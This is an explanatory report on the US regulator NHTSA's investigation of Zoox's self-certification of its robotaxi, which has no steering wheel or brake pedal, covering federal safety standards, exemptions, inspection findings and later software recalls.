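# The US investigation of Zoox's claim that its driverless vehicle met federal safety standards

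## How does a carmaker certify its own vehicle in the United States?

Zoox is an Amazon-owned robotaxi company in Foster City, California. It builds an electric passenger vehicle with no place for a human driver. The vehicle has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors and can travel with either end forward. On 30 June 2022 Zoox certified that it met every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS), the numbered US rules that set minimum safety performance for vehicles and their equipment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces those rules. Its *ODI Resume* (2023), the opening record of the case, shows that the agency asked Zoox to justify the claim in September 2022 and opened a formal investigation on 3 March 2023. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that in August 2025 NHTSA exempted the vehicles for demonstration use, closed the investigation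 and required Zoox to remove its statements that they complied with the standards. An exemption for commercial service followed in July 2026.

Zoox developed the vehicle, the driving software and the taxi service together. In its answer to NHTSA's questions, Zoox (2022) described four-wheel steering, doors that open sideways instead of swinging out, a horseshoe-shaped airbag, and cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) with overlapping views all around the vehicle. These sensors are part of the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive in place of a human. Zoox owns and runs the fleet rather than selling the vehicles, which matters for enforcement.

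### From standard to label

Zoox did not need government approval before certifying its vehicle. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, a system known as self-certification. NHTSA called this a "foundational responsibility" of manufacturers in its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, the legally binding demand for information it issued in September 2022.

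NHTSA writes the federal safety standards, and counted more than 60 in force in a notice interpreting the Act (NHTSA, 2020). Each standard must be practicable and meet a need for safety. It must also be stated in objective terms, so that a vehicle passes or fails on an instrument reading rather than an inspector's opinion.

The maker then picks a category for its vehicle, which determines which standards apply. A low-speed vehicle, the class NHTSA created for golf carts and similar vehicles driven on streets, has to meet only one standard, No. 500. Zoox evaluated its vehicle against more than two dozen. The company could have called it a multipurpose passenger vehicle, but chose passenger car, went through the standards for that class, and judged whether each requirement applied to a vehicle of this design. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it said it would look at how far the certificate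 depended on Zoox's decisions that certain standards did not apply.

Next, the maker needs grounds for believing that the vehicle complies. Physical tests are the obvious way to get them, but computer simulation, engineering analysis and even technical judgment are also acceptable. NHTSA has held since at least the early 1970s that the Act prescribes no particular method. Zoox started testing prototypes in 2018. It spent the eighteen months after the vehicle's unveiling in December 2020 on physical tests and evaluation, and hired many of the laboratories that NHTSA uses.

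Finally, the maker attaches a permanent label to the vehicle, which may then go on the road without prior approval. The maker does not have to file test reports, studies or anything else to show that the label is true. Zoox told NHTSA in the spring of 2022 that it was going to certify, and invited the agency to its premises, but neither step was needed for the certificate to be valid.

NHTSA checks vehicles after their makers have certified them. It typically buys new vehicles that already carry a certification label and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a vehicle seems to fail, the agency treats this as an "apparent noncompliance", which is not a final decision. It asks the maker for the basis of its certification and hears the maker's rebuttal. If the rebuttal does not persuade NHTSA, it pursues a recall, and most makers agree to one before the agency has to order it. NHTSA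 could hardly take the usual first step with Zoox, because the company kept its vehicles rather than selling them.

European countries use a system called type approval, in which a government authority must approve a vehicle type, based on tests, before the maker may sell it. The maker then certifies that each vehicle it builds matches the approved type. Under this system, a vehicle without a brake pedal would have needed government approval before it could be sold. The American system is faster for the maker and cheaper for the state, but it relies heavily on the maker interpreting the rules correctly.

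### The two legal limits

A carmaker that applies a false label can violate two sections of title 49 of the U.S. Code. Section 30112 forbids anyone to manufacture for sale, sell, import or introduce into interstate commerce a vehicle that fails an applicable standard or lacks a certification. Section 30115 forbids anyone to issue a certification if, "in exercising reasonable care", they have reason to know that it is "false or misleading in a material respect".

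The vehicle must comply with the standards, and the maker must have used reasonable care in concluding that it does. If the vehicle turns out not to comply, section 30112 does not apply to a maker that can establish that it had no reason to know of the noncompliance despite using reasonable care. That protects the maker from civil penalties, but it must still notify owners and repair the vehicles without charge. If the maker did not use reasonable care, its certification is not valid, and selling the vehicle is a violation even if no one has shown that it fails a standard.

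Neither section defines reasonable care. NHTSA has said that it depends on many factors, including the maker's resources, so the agency might expect less of a small firm than of a large one. The simplest way to show reasonable care is to follow the agency's test procedure exactly. A maker can also use a modified procedure if it can show that the changes were unlikely to significantly affect the result.

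Section 30112 also lets some manufacturers put noncompliant vehicles on public roads solely for testing, provided they agree not to sell them afterwards. Congress limited this exception to companies that had already distributed certified vehicles in the US when it passed the provision in December 2015. General Motors and Ford had done so for decades, but Zoox was founded in 2014 and did not reveal its vehicle until 2020. Zoox tested its driving system on public roads in converted Toyota Highlanders. In practice, it needed either a valid certificate or an exemption to use its own vehicle there.

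### What a standard requires and how NHTSA tests it

Most of the argument over Zoox's certificate depends on the difference between a performance requirement and a test procedure. NHTSA has used FMVSS No. 302, on the flammability of car interiors, as an example. The performance requirement is that seat cushions, floor coverings and other interior materials must not burn faster than 102 millimetres (4 inches) a minute. In the test procedure, a laboratory cuts a strip of the material, 102 millimetres wide and 356 long where possible, clamps it between two U-shaped frames, and burns it in a metal cabinet.

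If a piece of trim is too small to fit the frames, the laboratory cannot follow the procedure exactly. The trim must still stay under the burn limit, and if it burns up immediately, NHTSA can pursue a recall.

A car without a steering wheel raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. FMVSS No. 126 requires electronic stability control, which brakes the car automatically to prevent a loss of control. The standard also limits how the car may rotate and move sideways during a violent manoeuvre. NHTSA's procedure uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern, which it cannot do in a car without one.

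In 2016, when Google asked about a car without driving controls, NHTSA answered that a maker could not certify to a standard unless the agency had some way to verify compliance. The maker of such a car therefore had to wait for new test procedures or ask for an exemption. NHTSA withdrew this position in December 2020 as a misreading of the Act. A maker that uses reasonable care may now certify that a vehicle with no steering wheel meets the stability control standard, even though the agency cannot run its own test on that vehicle. The maker can rely, for instance, on simulations or on tests that steer the vehicle by other means.

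This was a real loosening, and Zoox later quoted the notice in its own defence, but another passage in the notice is very awkward for the company. FMVSS No. 135, on brakes, requires that the driver operate the service brakes with a foot control. If the pedal had appeared only in the test procedure, a vehicle without one could still have been certified. Because the pedal is a requirement, NHTSA wrote that the maker of a vehicle without one could not certify it and would have to seek an exemption until the agency changed the rule. About eighteen months later, Zoox certified a vehicle with no pedal, having interpreted requirements of this kind in light of their safety purpose.

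NHTSA also explained in 2020 how it would police vehicles that it could not fully test. It might demand the maker's evidence and look for flaws in it, repeat the maker's tests, or run whatever parts of the official test still worked. It could find some violations, such as a missing warning light that the standards require, just by looking at the vehicle.

### Permission instead of compliance

A maker whose vehicle does not meet a standard can ask to be excused from it. Two routes matter for driverless vehicles.

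The first, the demonstration exemption, is in section 30114(a) of the U.S. Code. It lets the Secretary of Transportation exempt a vehicle entirely from the section 30112 ban, on terms the Secretary considers necessary for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display. Ordinary commercial service is not among the listed purposes. The subsection does not cap the number of vehicles or require public consultation.

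The commercial exemption is the more demanding route. It comes from section 30113, set out in the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*, and from the regulation that implements it, 49 CFR Part 555. It excuses a vehicle temporarily from particular standards and leaves the rest in force. NHTSA described the effect of such a grant in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, its 2026 notice on Zoox's later request: the company could manufacture the vehicles for sale, sell them or deploy them. To get that far, a maker has to apply, and NHTSA has to publish the application for comment and find that an exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the Act. The agency must also accept at least one of four grounds:

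- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a maker that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
- It would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Compliance would prevent the maker from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as one that complies.

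Only companies that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in their most recent year of production are eligible for a hardship exemption. An exemption on any of the other three grounds covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the US in any 12-month period, according to the statute's text in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30113*. Those exemptions last up to two years and hardship exemptions up to three, according to PolicyRisk's summary, and a maker can reapply when one runs out.

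By the time Zoox certified its vehicle, one driverless vehicle had received an exemption through the commercial route. The delivery company Nuro petitioned on 23 October 2018, and NHTSA granted the petition on 11 February 2020, nearly sixteen months later. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) exempted the company's R2X from three requirements: mirrors, a standard windshield, and a time limit on the backup camera's display. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Grants Low-Speed Driverless Delivery Vehicle Safety Exemption* (2020) reported that the exemption covered up to 5,000 vehicles.

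The R2X was a weak precedent for a robotaxi. It carried only cargo, could not exceed 25 miles an hour, and, as a low-speed vehicle, was not required to have human driving controls. NHTSA could reason that a windshield would not protect anyone because the vehicle carried no people. Zoox, however, wanted to carry passengers in a vehicle it had classified as a passenger car.

General Motors had faced a problem closer to Zoox's. In January 2018 it asked NHTSA to let it deploy a car based on the Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals. The request concerned parts of 16 standards, and NHTSA did not invite comment on it until March 2019, in *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption*. In October 2020, with the petition still undecided, GM's self-driving subsidiary Cruise said that it would be withdrawn in favour of one for a new vehicle, the Origin, according to The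 Star's *Cruise, GM to seek US okay for self-driving vehicle without pedal* (2020).

GM's Origin closely resembled the Zoox robotaxi, with two rows of seats facing each other, sliding doors, and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. GM petitioned NHTSA on 17 February 2022 for relief from parts of six standards (Federal Register, 2022). Ford also had a petition pending, which NHTSA had received on 28 July 2021, for parts of seven standards.

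When Zoox certified its vehicle, GM's first petition was no longer pending, and neither Ford's petition nor GM's petition for the Origin had reached public comment. NHTSA published both three weeks later, on 21 July 2022. Ford withdrew its petition on 13 February 2023, after about a year and a half, according to NHTSA's *Ford Motor Company* (2023). GM eventually withdrew the Origin petition too. Shepardson wrote that the GM and Ford proposals "lingered for years", which is fair for GM but slightly overstates the agency's delay in Ford's case.

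Zoox told NHTSA that it certified the vehicle because it had designed it from the beginning to meet the existing standards, without relying on exemptions or rule changes.

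## How did Zoox justify certifying a vehicle without driving controls?

NHTSA demanded an explanation on 6 September 2022, about ten weeks after Zoox certified the vehicle. Its Special Order contained 20 requests and gave the company until 7 November to answer. A responsible officer of Zoox had to sign the answers under oath, and where NHTSA asked for a written explanation, the company could not just refer to documents. An incomplete or untruthful response could cost Zoox $24,423 a day, up to $122,106,996 for a related series of violations. Anyone who falsified or withheld information could face up to 15 years in prison.

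### What NHTSA wanted to know

Some of NHTSA's requests were routine, such as those for the vehicle's weight, top speed and the number of vehicles certified. The agency also asked about any sign that the vehicle failed a standard, including results from tests that Zoox had dismissed as invalid. Most of the other requests concerned things that a human driver uses and this vehicle lacks.

NHTSA first asked whether the vehicle had a driver. Federal rules define the driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". Read literally, this definition fits nobody in a Zoox robotaxi. FMVSS No. 101, the standard on controls and displays, requires that the driver be able to operate certain controls and see certain warning lights. A maker might argue that these requirements have no purpose in a vehicle without a driver, or that the automated driving system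 (ADS) is the driver and can operate the controls without a dashboard.

NHTSA had given some support to the idea that software could be a vehicle's driver. In February 2016 it told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver of the company's proposed car, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver*. In 2020 the agency withdrew the letter's statements about test procedures but left those about drivers in place. But when it revised its rules on protecting occupants in a crash in March 2022, it deliberately left the official definition of "driver" unchanged. The word appears in many other standards, and NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) gave the need for more research on those standards as one reason for waiting.

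NHTSA also told Zoox to identify every standard, or part of one, that it considered inapplicable because the vehicle had no human driver or no equipment for one. For each, Zoox had to explain its reasoning and say whether its certification depended on that reasoning. The answers would show how much the certification relied on legal interpretation rather than testing.

Several requests dealt with particular equipment:

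- **Wipers.** FMVSS No. 104 requires every vehicle to have a power-driven windshield wiping system. Zoox had written on Twitter that cars need wipers to keep rain from blocking visibility, adding: "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue." For certification purposes, however, the company had classified the vehicle as a passenger car.
- **Mirrors.** NHTSA asked whether the vehicle had inside and outside mirrors that show objects at their natural size, and a rearview image that met FMVSS No. 111. If Zoox thought that any of these requirements did not apply, it had to explain why.
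- **Turn signals.** NHTSA asked whether turning the steering wheel cancelled the signals and whether a person could switch them on by hand. If not, Zoox had to explain how the vehicle met FMVSS No. 108.
- **Front and rear.** Many requirements depend on which end of a vehicle is which. Headlamps go on the front of a car, for example, and tail lamps on the back. Zoox had to say how it had decided which end was the front of a vehicle that travels both ways, how that decision affected the certification, and whether the vehicle could go in reverse.

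In its two most pointed requests to Zoox, NHTSA quoted its own earlier statements. One request concerned the brake pedal, and the other concerned a footnote in the March 2022 rule.

### Zoox's answer

Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, signed the reply on the day it was due. Zoox stood by the certificate and described how it had tested the vehicle. For 20 standards, the company used NHTSA's published test procedures as written. For four more, it made minor adjustments to the procedures. For the remaining three, it developed its own way of applying the vehicle's controls and left the rest of NHTSA's procedure unchanged.

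Zoox did not name those three standards in the public part of its answer. They probably include the standards for stability control and brakes, because NHTSA's tests for those use a steering wheel and a brake pedal. A test engineer could instead send the vehicle electronic commands to steer or brake and take the same measurements.

The count may accurately describe the testing, but it does not show whether the vehicle complied, because it covers only the standards that Zoox considered applicable, and the company also judged which requirements within each standard applied. If Zoox decided that a requirement for a mirror did not apply to its vehicle, there was no mirror to test, and the count would be the same whether or not that decision was right.

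NHTSA released Zoox's answer with nearly all the standard-by-standard replies blacked out, including the one on the brake pedal, so outsiders can follow the company's general legal argument but not how it applied that argument to most of the disputed equipment. Zoox had labelled some of its attachments as confidential business information. One of the few complete replies concerns the vehicle identification number, which Zoox attached on the same day as the certification label. Zoox filed the last of the related information with NHTSA on 17 October 2022, three weeks before it answered the order.

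Zoox also said that it had not built the vehicle for sale and had no dealer or distributor to certify it to, but had applied the label anyway. This looks like a fallback argument. The law requires a manufacturer to certify a vehicle to the distributor or dealer at delivery, so a company that keeps its own fleet might argue that it does not have to certify its vehicles to anyone. The argument would probably not have helped Zoox much, since the ban on noncompliant vehicles also covers introducing them into interstate commerce.

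### The argument from purpose

Some federal standards, in Zoox's words, "could be read to require" particular hardware or manual controls. For each such requirement, the company looked at its safety purpose, its origins and NHTSA's reasons for adopting it, and then considered how to meet the same need in a vehicle that drives itself.

Zoox based its method on the Safety Act, which defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for performance and requires each standard to meet a need for safety. When NHTSA writes a standard, it must consider whether the standard is reasonable, practicable and appropriate for the type of vehicle. Zoox concluded that what a standard requires must be connected to a safety need. The argument might apply to windshield wipers, for example, which keep the windshield clear so that the driver can see the road. If nobody drives by looking through the windshield, the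 need is to keep the sensors clear, and wipers on the glass don't do that.

Zoox's argument is persuasive as a case for changing the rules but incomplete as a reading of the existing ones. The provisions it cited set out what NHTSA should consider when writing a standard. They do not obviously allow a manufacturer to set aside part of a finished standard because its purpose no longer seems to apply. To address this, Zoox pointed to cases in which NHTSA itself had read a standard flexibly to accommodate new technology.

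Zoox's best precedent was a letter that NHTSA sent to Toyota in October 1999 about a hybrid car. FMVSS No. 102 required that the engine starter not work while the transmission was in a forward or reverse drive position. Toyota's hybrid automatically shut off and restarted its gasoline engine as needed, including in Drive. NHTSA acknowledged that the car would not comply with a literal reading of the rule. But the rule was meant to stop a parked car from lurching when someone started it, and the driver could turn on Toyota's hybrid only in Park. The agency decided to read the provision as applying to "driver activation" of the starter, and said it intended to update the text.

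This supports Zoox, because NHTSA departed from the literal words of a standard when a new design served the same purpose. But NHTSA supplied that reading after Toyota asked how the standard applied to its car. When Honda later asked about its own hybrid system, NHTSA went back to the wording it had given Toyota. Zoox decided for itself what the standards allowed, and the precedent does not quite cover a manufacturer reading a rule by its purpose, especially where the agency has already published a different reading.

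The other main precedent, NHTSA's *15-005347 BMW Brake Transmission Shift Interlock v5*, is a January 2016 letter about a remote parking system. The driver stood within six feet of the car and held down a button on the key fob while the car parked itself. FMVSS No. 114 requires a lock that keeps the transmission in Park until the service brake is "depressed". In BMW's system, a pump applied the brakes before the car could leave Park, without anyone pressing a pedal.

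NHTSA accepted BMW's design because it found the standard's wording ambiguous. The standard referred to depressing the brake, but people depress a brake pedal and apply a brake. The standard also did not specify that a driver's foot had to do the pressing. The lock was meant to stop a child left alone in a car from shifting it out of Park, and BMW's system still did that.

Zoox cited the letter to show that a vehicle can apply its own brakes where a standard seems to call for a driver to do it. That is correct for FMVSS No. 114, but NHTSA could be flexible there because that standard did not mention a foot, and the brake standard does. NHTSA also assumed in the letter that BMW's cars had a foot control for the brakes.

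Paul Hemmersbaugh, NHTSA's chief counsel, signed the BMW letter on 4 January 2016 and the Google letter a month later. NHTSA was willing to treat software as a driver, but according to Fortune (2016), the agency said in the Google letter that it could not immediately waive the requirement for foot-operated brakes.

### The brake pedal as a test case

The brake standard, FMVSS No. 135, is the clearest test of Zoox's reasoning. Section 5.3.1 requires a foot control to activate the service brakes, and the robotaxi has none. Zoox and NHTSA both relied on NHTSA's notice of 21 December 2020 on test procedures and certification.

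Zoox quoted NHTSA's statement that a careful manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if the agency cannot run its own test on it. This helps Zoox with much of the brake standard, because in the section 7 road tests a tester applies specified forces to the brake pedal. Under that statement, Zoox could operate the brakes another way and certify the vehicle on the results, if its method was sound.

NHTSA relied on its brake pedal example, which appears three pages later and rules out certifying a vehicle without a pedal to section 5.3.1. The two statements do not conflict, because the pedal has two roles in the standard. Section 7 uses it to carry out a test, while section 5.3.1 requires the vehicle to have one.

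In the public part of its answer, Zoox does not mention the brake pedal example, although it quotes another sentence from the same page. Zoox wrote that manufacturers must exercise reasonable care to ensure that their products conform, and then quoted NHTSA: "If they do, they may certify the vehicle as compliant." Read that way, a manufacturer may certify a vehicle if it has exercised reasonable care. In the notice, however, the quoted sentence follows a statement that manufacturers must determine whether their vehicles comply, so the first "they" most naturally means the vehicles. On that reading, a manufacturer may certify a vehicle if it complies, which is a stricter condition than reasonable care. Just before that passage, NHTSA had written that its new position did not make any standard inapplicable to automated vehicles.

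The notice gave Zoox some support. In it, NHTSA criticised its own 2016 position for forcing manufacturers into particular designs, and stressed that safety standards are about performance. A pedal is a design feature, while passengers and pedestrians need the vehicle to stop, which a computer can do without a pedal. But NHTSA was objecting to design restrictions that came in through test procedures and that it had never openly adopted as requirements. The foot control was an express requirement, and in a footnote to the same notice NHTSA named the brake pedal, along with the sun visor, as equipment that standards specifically require.

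NHTSA (2019) had already drawn this distinction in a request for public comment on crash avoidance standards, separating standards that require a manual control from those that only use one in a compliance test.

Zoox also knew the agency's position. It sent NHTSA a comment dated 20 January 2021, the last day for comments on the notice, and the Special Order refers to the company's "stated disagreement" with the agency's position on FMVSS No. 135. NHTSA asked what part that disagreement had played in the decision to certify, but Zoox's reply is among those blacked out.

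An agency's interpretation of its own rule is not a court judgment, and Zoox was free to disagree with it. Stating the disagreement openly was also better than hiding it. But Zoox certified the vehicle more than seventeen months after that comment, and NHTSA had not changed its position. This made it harder for Zoox to say it had exercised reasonable care and had no reason to doubt the certificate.

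Zoox's reading of the notice therefore holds for the brake tests but not for the brake pedal. NHTSA's reading is much stronger on the pedal, because the agency had already said in 2020 that removing this requirement would take a rule change. Zoox may still have been right that a driverless vehicle can be safe without a pedal. NHTSA later proposed changing the rule to drop the pedal requirement for such vehicles while keeping the stopping-distance requirements, according to The Drive's *Traffic regulators vow to unleash innovation by eliminating robotaxi brake pedals*.

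### Footnote 29

NHTSA based its other objection on the occupant protection rule it published on 30 March 2022, three months before Zoox certified the vehicle. The rule revised the crash protection standards, known as the 200 series, which had been written as if every vehicle had a driver's seat and a steering wheel. In a vehicle without manual controls, for example, the left front seat now counts as a passenger seat and must give the same protection as the right front seat.

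Zoox cited these amendments approvingly in its answer, as clarifying how the standards apply to vehicles without manual controls. NHTSA also wrote that manual controls are "logically unnecessary" in vehicles driven only by an ADS, which seemed to favour Zoox even more, but it warned in footnote 29 to that sentence that a maker would probably still need other rule changes, or an exemption, before it could manufacture such a vehicle for sale. It gave the example of the 100 series, the standards on avoiding crashes, which include those on brakes, mirrors, lamps and wipers. In the Special Order, NHTSA asked Zoox to explain how its vehicle could comply without an exemption.

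The footnote is weaker evidence against Zoox than the brake pedal passage. NHTSA wrote that changes would "likely" be necessary, and it did not say which requirement a particular vehicle would fail. Zoox could also point out that the footnote refers to vehicles manufactured for sale. But elsewhere in the rule, the agency said makers might need an exemption to introduce automated vehicles into interstate commerce even if they did not sell them.

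The footnote does show that NHTSA did not think the 2022 rule covered vehicles like Zoox's. The agency had limited the rule to vehicles with conventional, forward-facing front seats. It said it needed more research on the risks of other arrangements, including rear-facing seats and "campfire" seating, in which passengers face each other. NHTSA was still working through the 100 series in March 2026, when its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposed to excuse vehicles without manual controls from displaying the transmission position.

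### From questions to an investigation

Zoox's answer did not satisfy NHTSA. On 3 March 2023, almost four months after receiving it, the agency opened a formal investigation, called an audit query (AQ23001), into the process and technical data behind the certificate. It listed one vehicle as under investigation.

NHTSA said it would consider how far the certification depended on "unilaterally developed test procedures" or on decisions that certain standards did not apply because of the vehicle's unusual configuration. Zoox had devised its own way of applying the controls for three standards, which fits the concern about test procedures. Under the 2020 notice, a maker could do this, so the agency would have to examine whether the methods were sound. Decisions that a standard did not apply were a more serious problem for Zoox, because a good test cannot make up for required equipment that the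 vehicle lacks.

The formal investigation began in March 2023. Some reports date it to 2022 because they count from the Special Order, and NHTSA was already questioning the certificate by then. NHTSA described the order and Zoox's reply when it opened the investigation.

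## What did the federal inspectors find?

NHTSA could not buy a Zoox robotaxi and send it to a laboratory, so in 2024 it sent three employees to a Zoox site in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, a set of scales and masking tape. The agency examined two vehicles. In December 2024, almost two and a half years after Zoox certified the vehicle, NHTSA gave the company a report of apparent noncompliances with eight federal standards.

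NHTSA did not publish the report. The Washington Post obtained copies from the California and Nevada motor vehicle departments through public records requests. Its article, which also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), is the main public account of the findings. When NHTSA closed the case, it mentioned "multiple apparent noncompliances" but did not list them.

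The inspectors used basic tools, but these were enough to establish that the vehicle had no brake pedal. The findings could have led to a recall, but they were not a final decision that Zoox had broken the law.

### Which eight standards?

The Philadelphia Inquirer article named five of the problems. The vehicles had no brake pedal, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers or defoggers, and their windshields were not made of the required type of glass. The article did not name the other three standards.

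Zoox later asked for an exemption from parts of eight standards, which NHTSA listed in a Federal Register notice in March 2026. Public evidence confirms that five of these were among the eight in the inspectors' findings, but not whether the other three were.

| Standard in Zoox's exemption application | Matching problem named in the 2025 article |
|---|---|
| No. 103, windshield defrosting and defogging | No defoggers |
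| No. 104, windshield wiping and washing | No wipers |
| No. 108, lamps and associated equipment | None |
| No. 111, rear visibility | No rearview mirrors |
| No. 135, light vehicle brakes | No brake pedal |
| No. 201, occupant protection in interior impact | None |
| No. 205, glazing materials | Wrong type of windshield glass |
| No. 208, occupant crash protection | None |

There are some clues about the rest. In 2022, NHTSA asked whether a person could switch on the turn signals by hand, as No. 108 seemed to require. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox wrote that the agency considered certain "hand and foot controls" mandatory, which would fit a finding about the turn signals. No. 201 contains the sun visor requirement, and NHTSA had said in 2020 that a standard specifically requires visors. But a company can ask for an exemption from requirements that no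 inspector has raised, so the matching totals are weak evidence.

### Equipment for a driver, and glass for everyone

Four of the five known problems concern equipment for a human driver: mirrors, wipers, defoggers and a brake pedal. Zoox told the Post that this was "equipment that makes sense for vehicles with human drivers", but not for a vehicle that no human can operate. The company maintained that the robotaxi complied with the standards, and it sent NHTSA a formal response to the inspection report.

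Zoox had a reasonable point about safety. Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law who studies automated vehicles, said the findings did not necessarily mean that the vehicle was inherently unsafe. The findings also did not show how well its driving system could handle traffic. For example, the lack of windshield wipers does not show whether the vehicle can keep its cameras and lidar clean in the rain, and a missing pedal does not show how quickly it stops.

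The missing steering wheel was not a violation, because NHTSA had changed the occupant protection standards in 2022. The agency had not made a similar change to the brake standard, which still required a foot control.

A vehicle may legally omit the steering wheel but must have a brake pedal, and Zoox tried to use this oddity in its argument. The company wrote in June 2025 that NHTSA had already accepted that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were unnecessary. It suggested that this could make the remaining requirements look ambiguous, and that NHTSA could resolve the ambiguity by reinterpreting them. The argument is not very strong. The rules were inconsistent because NHTSA had updated one group of standards before another, but the sentence requiring a foot control was still clear.

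The glazing requirement is harder to dismiss, because passengers sit behind the glass. An ordinary windshield is two sheets of glass with a layer of plastic between them that holds the pieces together when the glass breaks. The glazing standard is meant to reduce injuries to people who hit the glass, keep them from being thrown through it, and give the driver a clear view. Only the last purpose depends on having a driver. Nuro's cargo vehicle could do without a standard windshield because it carried no people, but a robotaxi carries passengers.

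Michael Brooks, executive director of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, called the glass "a big screwup on their part". He said it raised the question of whether the vehicle had other problems that only crash tests would reveal. Inspectors with hand tools could not check for such problems, and outsiders could not check Zoox's own test results.

Brooks's concern is fair, but the finding does not show that the windshield was dangerous. The article did not say what glass Zoox had used or how it behaved in a crash. Zoox's statement did not address the glass. It said the company's recent discussions with NHTSA were about mirrors, wipers, a defroster and the brake pedal. Zoox later also sought an exemption from part of the glazing standard. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, issued in July 2026, includes that exemption on the basis that the vehicle is at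 least as safe overall as a compliant one.

### Had Zoox gambled on the regulator?

Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized Zoox's conduct much more harshly than its equipment. He described its approach as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later", a bet that it could grow too quickly for regulators to keep up. He thought the report proved that Zoox was willing to bend the rules to make progress.

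Zoox knew NHTSA's position on the brake pedal and certified the vehicle anyway, which gives him a good deal of support. But the company had been open about its disagreement, and it did not expand very fast. NHTSA listed one vehicle when it opened the investigation in March 2023 and 64 when it closed the case in August 2025.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the industry leader, had avoided the problem by adapting ordinary cars and keeping their controls. By early 2025 it was providing 200,000 passenger trips a week. In January 2025 its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the law required cars certified to the federal standards to have "all of the human controls". She slightly overstated the requirement, since the inspectors did not object to the missing steering wheel, but NHTSA interpreted the brake pedal rule as Waymo did. NHTSA later described Zoox as "an outlier in the industry"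 for certifying its vehicles instead of seeking an exemption.

### Why did the robotaxis stay on the road?

Zoox began running its employee shuttle on public roads in Foster City on 11 February 2023, according to InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut*. NHTSA opened its formal investigation 20 days later. By early 2025, Zoox had a small pilot fleet in California and Nevada, had completed thousands of trips with employees and guests, and planned to open to the public in Las Vegas that year.

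Opening the investigation did not suspend Zoox's certificate, and the inspection report did not order a recall. Zoox continued to rely on the certificate. When it asked for an exemption in June 2025, it told NHTSA that it expected to keep running its existing robotaxis while the agency considered the request.

This carried a legal risk, because the whole fleet could have been in violation if NHTSA had made its findings final, and Zoox could not have added a brake pedal through a software update. But Zoox had some reason to think the agency might change its position. In January 2025, an industry group that represents the company asked NHTSA to reinterpret its rules for vehicles without traditional controls. The new transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called a path for more automated vehicles a priority. NHTSA told the Post that it was still talking to Zoox and was "considering all options".

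California requires automated test vehicles to comply with the federal standards, and Zoox had obtained its state permit by certifying that the robotaxi did. The state's motor vehicle department now had a federal report suggesting that the vehicle did not comply. Wansley said he did not know how the department could let Zoox continue testing "without some document from NHTSA that exempts Zoox from compliance".

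The department replied that it knew of the ongoing federal review and referred other questions to NHTSA and Zoox. NHTSA had not reached a final decision, but California was relying on a federal system that itself relied on the manufacturer's word, even after federal inspectors had disputed it. Nevada's motor vehicle department said it had not taken any action in response to the report.

### Driving faults and software recalls

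The federal standards covered equipment such as brakes, lamps and glass, and how a vehicle protected people in a crash. They did not include tests of whether software could recognise a cyclist or predict what another car would do, so the inspectors could have found that a vehicle complied even if it drove badly. NHTSA was still developing new safety requirements for automated vehicles in mid-2026, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

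NHTSA treats dangerous driving by software as a safety defect. A manufacturer has to recall a vehicle or its equipment for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, even if the defect violates no federal standard. Zoox could fix such a defect by sending new software to its own fleet, and it had no outside owners to notify.

The first of these cases involved Zoox's converted Toyota test cars. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, one braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle speeding up to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, another test car wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle travelling between lanes and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit it. Both cars were driving themselves with a safety driver on board.

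NHTSA opened a separate investigation, PE24015, on 10 May 2024. After analysing data on hard braking, it concluded that vehicles with Zoox's driving system had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries.

Zoox told the agency that it considered neither braking problem a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the severity was low. It filed a recall on 13 March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position", and NHTSA closed the investigation at the end of that month. Zoox had already updated the software in the Toyotas in July 2024 and in the robotaxis that November. The company said that neither problem had occurred in a robotaxi.

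A robotaxi and a passenger car collided in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. According to *Report 30610-10473*, Platform Aeronaut's copy of the crash report, the car seemed about to turn left across the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered to the right. The car stopped instead, and the two collided. The robotaxi was empty and nobody was hurt.

Zoox traced the crash to a prediction error. At more than 40 miles an hour, the software could predict with too much confidence that a car edging out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. It would then plan a path around the car's expected position, and could not react in time if the car stopped. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the company suspended all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later it resumed them in areas with maximum speeds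 below 40, and by 17 April it had updated every vehicle on public roads. The recall covered the affected software on 270 vehicles, including the Toyota test cars.

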